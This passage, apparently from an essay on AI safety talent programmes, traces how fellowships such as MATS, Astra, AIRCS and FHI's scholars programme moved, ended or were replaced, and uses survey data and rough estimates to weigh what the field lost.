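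A programme can also move because its funder thinks another organisation would run it better. Open Philanthropy handed funding for most university AI safety groups to Kairos because it thought the student organisers did better with more active support, which Kairos could provide more easily than a large funder. It said it had previously had no clear candidate to take on the groups.

The transfer still meant that organisers had to convince a different organisation, though one that probably knew more about running a group. The announcement did not say what would happen to the groups that Kairos did not take on.

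A smaller change in 2026 had no apparent connection with money. Principles of Intelligence had advertised a research residency for June with Iliad, another alignment organisation. The residency then became two new programmes on a different website, the Iliad Fellowship and a series of intensives. The organisers accepted applications to the residency as applications to the fellowship.

### Astra's two-year gap

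In late 2023 Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that had helped run MLAB and REMIX, invited applications for the first Astra Fellowship, which placed newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. The fellowship ran that winter alongside MATS, and one MATS scholar said they would have done Astra if MATS had not existed. After a pause of about two years, the next cohort started on 5 January 2026.

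Constellation does not seem to have said why it waited, but the reason was evidently not a poor first round. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page, over 80 percent of the first cohort now work full time in AI safety. Constellation also credits the fellowship with bringing together Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose work there became *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might develop. Some fellows might have entered the field anyway, but a funder would have had good reason to consider a second round.

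According to Kidd, former MATS staff went on to "(re)found" the Astra Fellowship. This suggests that Constellation needed new people to restart it, but it does not show that a staff shortage caused the gap. Lack of money is another possible cause, but nobody involved appears to have mentioned it.

Astra returned with better funding. In its first winter, Constellation had matched MATS's stipend of $30 an hour, or about $4,800 a month. By 2026 it offered fellows $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for computing for each fellow doing empirical research. The second cohort could choose between empirical research and a stream on strategy and governance. Constellation then scheduled another five-month round, which Linch advertised for September 2026 to February 2027. Astra therefore no longer counts as a programme that ran once and stopped, though it would have seemed like one in early 2025.

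### Why these programmes could move

A programme is much easier to move if the people who run it can leave its host without giving up their jobs. BlueDot's founders left the student group together, and MATS had already replaced its founders with people who did not need to stay at Stanford. Most members of the Centre for the Governance of AI were already based elsewhere when it left Oxford. FHI's research scholars, however, were employed by Oxford, so they could not leave the university and keep their jobs.

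The programmes also depended little on their hosts for teaching. BlueDot's courses were written down and taught in small groups, so other organisations could use them. MATS assigned one, Alignment 201, to its scholars in summer 2023, though about a quarter attended none of the discussions because many mentors had set their own reading. ARENA could also adapt MLAB's exercises without Redwood's staff. MATS, Pivotal and PIBBSS had less of a curriculum and relied mainly on mentors who worked for other organisations. Ten of the 15 mentors at MATS in summer 2023 had taught there the previous winter, so its relationships with them did not depend on Stanford. REMIX and AIRCS, by contrast, depended on particular research at Redwood and MIRI.

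Fiscal sponsors made the move simpler for MATS. Before MATS had its own legal entity, BERI and AI Safety Support could receive its grants, so the organisers didn't have to set one up while recruiting scholars. AI Safety Support had closed its advice service by the winter of 2023–24, but it still offered stipends to MATS scholars. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* shows that the charity remained involved even as MATS Research began to receive grants directly.

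A funder willing to continue was at least as important. Kidd told Haimes that MATS never took money from FTX and was careful about personnel and community health policies, but he thought it mattered more that he had tried to understand how Open Philanthropy made its decisions. MATS chose mentors through a committee of the experts Open Philanthropy would have consulted. Haimes worried that this meant choosing research to please a funder. Kidd denied it and said MATS had made these choices without consulting Open Philanthropy for at least two and a half years. He added that other funders had been more particular about what they would support.

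A funder does not need to approve each mentor if it already trusts the judgement of the people on the committee. MATS acknowledged in its winter report that the number of scholars it could support depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors. This probably made MATS more secure, but it would have been a poor strategy for AI Safety Camp, whose organisers refused to choose research subjects to suit a funder.

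These four programmes also changed while they were growing or could plan ahead, which gave them time to find staff and negotiate with funders. AI Safety Support and FHI had much less opportunity to do either. Willing and experienced staff were not enough to keep a programme going. Anna Salamon offered to run more workshops like AIRCS, but no new sponsor seems to have accepted.

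## What was lost and what was carried on

The programmes that ended gave newcomers five main things, most of which are available somewhere in late 2026, often to many more people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in technical AI safety research during 2026. By comparison, AIRCS had about 120 places a year, and FHI's Research Scholars Programme took 19 people in its first two cohorts.

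| What newcomers got | Ended programmes | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering instruction | MLAB | ARENA and bootcamps that use its curriculum |
| Training in theoretical alignment work | MIRI Summer Fellows Program, Refine | Month-long courses and a fellowship from Iliad |
| Small residential discussions with researchers | AIRCS, MIRI Summer Fellows Program | Three-day workshops from Kairos; student retreats |
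| Personal advice for people without contacts | AI Safety Support, Arkose | 80,000 Hours; volunteers |
| Paid time to explore without a fixed project | Research Scholars Programme | Nothing of similar length |

### What newcomers can find now

Engineering instruction has survived best, because other organisers could reuse Redwood's exercises. ARENA adapted them, and other bootcamps now follow ARENA's curriculum, including CAMBRIA, which a student group at MIT runs outside term time with a partner organisation. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, participants need only be comfortable with Python and know introductory linear algebra. MLAB was for strong programmers with about a year of university mathematics, so beginners have more choice now. *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026), a weekly newsletter, also lists eight-day technical bootcamps from ML4Good in England and France in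 September. These are open to people from all backgrounds, but they also have to cover strategy and governance in that time, whereas MLAB spent three weeks almost entirely on programming.

Theoretical training has recovered too, at least for mathematicians. Iliad, an alignment organisation, scheduled a three-week introductory course in Berkeley for August 2026, followed by four-week courses in London in September, Berkeley in October and London in November. It chooses participants by estimated mathematical ability, much as CFAR did for the first MIRI fellowship. Researchers with a doctorate or similar experience could apply for a three-month Iliad fellowship in London that began in September. MATS still has a theory track. A mathematician therefore had more chances to start in the autumn of 2026 than in any year of MIRI's fellowship, which ran once each summer. People who want to do conceptual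 work without much mathematics, as at Refine, have fewer options.

Students have better access to small residential discussions than other people do. In June 2026 Kairos held a three-day workshop in Oxford on the main arguments about risks from advanced AI and biotechnology, with guest speakers, career planning and individual conversations. Like AIRCS, it covered travel, meals and accommodation. MIT AI Alignment and its counterpart at Harvard hold a weekend retreat every semester for students, professors and people working in the field. Members of the MIT group also meet visiting researchers in small groups, and Nate Soares of MIRI was a recent guest. Membership is limited to people in the Boston area who already know the basics. AIRCS sought out working programmers who were new to the subject, and none of these events does.

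Personal advice is harder to assess, because a conversation leaves less of a public record than a course. 80,000 Hours still advises people individually, and AI Safety Quest offered volunteers when AI Safety Support closed. Group events provide some of the same help. In May 2026, BlueDot Impact held an online panel on how people in operations and field-building had entered the field. But the need seems to have grown. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience, who described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that almost every entry programme is for people who want to do research. For everyone else, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* considers personal connections the most promising way into a first job, and AI Safety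 Support had been especially useful to people without them.

No programme has obviously taken over Arkose's work of approaching experienced machine learning researchers, since most current programmes wait for people to apply. This gap may matter more now than when Arkose closed, because the field has plenty of junior researchers and too few senior ones to supervise them. According to the same review of hiring needs, organisations have become extremely selective because they want people who can work without much supervision.

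The clearest gap is paid time to explore. FHI paid scholars for two years and let them decide what to study. MATS and Astra pay well, but their fellows work with a mentor for a few months, and MATS applicants must choose particular mentors' projects at the last stage. MATS fellows can apply for another six to 12 months of funding, but by then they have usually chosen a subject. The closest match in the newsletter is a new residency in Beijing, where researchers direct their own work for three months alongside Chinese colleagues, though the announcement does not mention pay. An individual grant might give someone the same freedom, but not an institute of people to talk to. Sandberg concluded from FHI's history that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum, but few newcomers can get such funding now. However, some of FHI's scholars found that much freedom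 difficult, and many people are probably better off with a mentor and a deadline.

### What people say brought them into the field

The best early evidence comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. It covered work on long-term risks in general, including engineered pandemics as well as AI. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and paid $200 to each of the 217 who replied, for a form that probably took about three hours.

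For the survey, staff and advisers chose people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable, and some of the advisers worked for organisations it asked about. The sample therefore did not represent everyone who had tried to enter the field. Rose acknowledges in *Introduction & Takeaways* that it consists mainly of success stories. People who attended a workshop and lost interest, or who could never get a place, are mostly missing.

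Respondents first had to think of "factors which you think significantly increased your expected positive impact on the world", compared with people of similar ability and background. They could name anything, including a parent or a book, and then picked the four that mattered most. Later they rated 34 influences from a list and named the three that had helped them most.

FHI did well on several measures, along with 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. CFAR was in a second group that did well on some measures but not others. On the open question, CFAR and FHI ranked fourth and fifth, although fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named each among their top four factors.

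It is hard to judge the individual programmes from these results. Open Philanthropy divided the credit for AIRCS and the MIRI summer fellowship equally between MIRI and CFAR, as Anna Salamon had recommended, and did not publish separate scores for the programmes. FHI's score covers all its work. The timing was also unfavourable, since Rose thought most of the influences had occurred between 2015 and 2018, and AIRCS and the Research Scholars Programme both began only in 2018. Many of their participants would not yet have been prominent enough for an invitation.

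Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023. Respondents included staff at AI companies and safety organisations and some promising people early in their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya Bergal, includes some of the answers to the question about the four most important influences. Bergal now works for the same funder on grants that bring people into the field.

| Influence, 2023 | Respondents naming it in their top four (of 329) |
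|---|---|
| University groups | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 |
| FHI | 9 |
| MLAB or REMIX | 7 |
| SERI MATS | 6 |
| AI Safety Fundamentals course, online | 5 |

Seven people is 2 percent of the sample, but MLAB and REMIX had only about 100 to 120 places between them, so about one participant in 15 named the programmes in this survey. The survey cannot have reached every participant. University groups received many more mentions but had contact with far more people. AIRCS is not in the published table, but some respondents may have named it, because the table covers only the more common answers.

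Sixty percent of respondents listed a programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded. She had reasons to emphasise this result, because her team had used the survey to judge its own grants and she was trying to persuade more people to do such work. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that careers depend entirely on chance or temperament.

More recently, MATS (2026) surveyed its former fellows in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, but this holds only if the last three answers are combined, since skills were the most common single answer. MATS warned that enthusiastic and successful fellows were more likely to reply, so it treated the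 results as an upper limit on its effect.

People are also inconsistent when they describe what influenced them. Rose looked closely at 50 of the responses from 2020 and found that about a fifth of these people named one organisation, written work or discussion group on the open question, but preferred another they had not mentioned when they saw a list. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when it was listed, but only 13th or 15th when respondents had to name influences unprompted. Open Philanthropy suspected that some had simply answered whether they liked an organisation. The replies were not anonymous, and many respondents might one day want a grant.

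Another difficulty is that most people have several influences, and each can be given full credit. Bergal's brief career histories of people whose work she values include that of Gabe, a student who joined a discussion group at Harvard, went to a long workshop in California, attended REMIX, interned at Redwood, led the Harvard group and eventually joined OpenAI. He might not have reached OpenAI without REMIX, or heard of REMIX without the Harvard group. If both claim him as a success, he will be counted twice in the total.

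### How many people the field may have lost

How much was lost when a programme ended depends on what its participants would have done without it. At eight workshops a year with about 15 participants each, AIRCS, for example, would have about 120 places a year. Suppose everyone who attended went on to work in AI safety. If 10 percent of them would not have entered the field by another route, the field would lose about 12 people in a year without workshops. The loss would be about 36 people at 30 percent and 72 at 60 percent.

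Not everyone did go on to work in the field, of course, so the calculation needs a second share:

*people lost per year = places × share who enter the field × share of those with no other route*

| Share of participants who enter the field | 10% had no other route | 30% had no other route | 60% had no other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| Half | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| A quarter | 3 | 9 | 18 |

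Every percentage in this table is an assumption. Nobody seems to have measured either share for AIRCS. Some people came more than once, so 120 places would have meant fewer than 120 people.

The field grew by an average of perhaps 120 full-time workers a year between 2017 and 2025, which gives a rough check on the highest figure. A loss of 72 a year would mean that one series of short workshops could have accounted for more than half of that growth through people nobody else would have recruited, which is hard to believe. At the low end, MIRI's research team grew by about four people a year while AIRCS was running, and MIRI said that other organisations had also hired participants. A loss of between three and 18 people a year seems more plausible than 36 or 72, but the evidence cannot narrow the range much further.

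The share with no other route was also probably highest just after AIRCS stopped, because the pandemic forced other residential programmes to move online or cancel in 2020, and the Cambridge course and MATS did not begin until 2021. But someone who missed a workshop in 2020 could often find another way in a year or two later, in which case the field lost only some of that person's time. Bergal recounts that Ryan Kidd, for example, had applied to FHI without success before he joined the MATS pilot.

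If 36 of the 120 participants never entered the field, and the other 84 entered two months later than they would have with a workshop, the delays alone would add up to 14 years of lost work. Two months is the middle of the range that people most often gave Arkose when estimating how much its calls had sped them up. A five-day workshop might have had a larger effect than a phone call, or might mainly have attracted people who were about to enter anyway.

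A second route does not always make up for the loss, because the person who takes it may displace someone else. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and it made about 120 offers. If a programmer who might have gone to AIRCS took one of those places, another applicant would miss out. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, apparently because they cannot find enough applicants who meet their standards. An additional applicant who met those standards would displace nobody.

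The calculation also leaves out what the recruits would have done. MIRI wanted programmers for research that it soon judged to have largely failed. If AIRCS had recruited five more programmers for that project in 2020, the field would have gained five people but not much useful work, at least until they found something else to do. Losing people who went from the workshops to work elsewhere would have been a greater loss.

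### Were the endings good for the field?

Sandberg warned in FHI's final report that organisations can lose sight of their mission and survive only to consume resources, "preventing the flowering of the new". He thought FHI had closed before that happened and had led to several new organisations and fields of study. He was consoling himself and his colleagues for a closure they had not wanted, but the warning is sensible and applies well to some other programmes. AIRCS recruited for research that MIRI lost confidence in, and REMIX taught methods that Redwood's leaders already doubted. Running either out of habit for a few more years would have wasted money and participants' time.

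It fits AI Safety Support and Arkose much less well. Both stopped when they ran out of money. Neither had finished what it set out to do or found the work pointless, and the people they served still have trouble getting the same help.

A related argument is that specialised organisations can bring in newcomers more efficiently than researchers who would rather be doing research. For example, Adam, one of the people Bergal describes, met Buck Shlegeris at a Harvard retreat, then did MATS at Redwood and stayed. Redwood supervised him, but MATS handled much of the organisation, so Redwood found a researcher without writing a curriculum, arranging housing or interrupting its work for three weeks. If this is typical, Redwood may have lost little by ending MLAB.

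The successors reach more people in engineering and theory, but it is less clear whether they are as open to outsiders. FHI took many scholars whom nobody on its selection committee knew, but programmes now receive so many applications that they have to use quicker selection methods. For summer 2026, MATS had a language model reject applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then score the rest. In the empirical track, research skills counted for 50 percent of the score, technical ability for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the projects they wanted to join. This would reduce the total for an applicant with 80 out of 100 in all three categories from 80 to 64. About 600 people went through to the next stage.

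This is a reasonable way to find people who can contribute within ten weeks, and probably fairer than relying on personal contacts, but it makes entry harder for a capable person from an unrelated field, whom FHI might have taken a chance on. Introductory courses are still very open. MIT AI Alignment's eight-week reading group, for example, requires no background and meets weekly over dinner in groups of about ten. Outsiders have more difficulty when they finish such a course and compete for a paid place. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rate of many research fellowships below 3 percent, based on its author's unpublished research, and argues that at such rates good candidates will often be rejected by chance.

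Unusual research directions also still receive support, but from fewer programmes. Iliad and Principles of Intelligence support mathematics and ideas from other sciences. Nobody seems to have replaced the broad macrostrategy research that FHI's scholars could do, or Refine's search for entirely new approaches. Refine found none by its organiser's own standard, so there is a stronger case for regretting the loss of FHI, whose scholars produced influential work on several subjects. Sandberg acknowledges that many of the organisations FHI inspired are unlike it or have different goals. One former member told him that an administrator could not recreate FHI by copying its structure, because it had depended on a few rare people and the way they thought together. The same person believed that this intellectual culture had spread to other groups, though that is hard to check.

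Bergal argues that the field undervalues bringing people in. She thinks many people now taking jobs at large safety organisations could do more good by founding or helping to lead a programme for newcomers. She also argues that an event can change people's careers without being exceptionally well run, particularly when they meet others at the same stage. If she is right, some organisers gave up too easily when they went back to research. However, she funds such programmes, so she sees more of their successes than a researcher would. Her argument also depends on the organisers being less productive at research than the people they recruit, and Adam Shimi of Refine believed he was more productive than his recruits. A LessWrong reader responding to her post expected donors connected with Anthropic to provide much more money soon, which would make capable people scarcer than funding.

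Experienced organisers are scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that hardly anyone outside the field has done this work, and that even a junior organiser needs to know the field's people, institutions and current disagreements. Hepburn, Linsefors and Shimi had all learnt much of this before they moved to other work. Some of what organisers learnt is in writing, including Shimi's assessment of Refine and Hadshar and Lorch's assessment of FHI's summer fellowship. A new organiser can read these, but will still have to find mentors and persuade funders without the contacts that Shimi, Hadshar and Lorch had built up.
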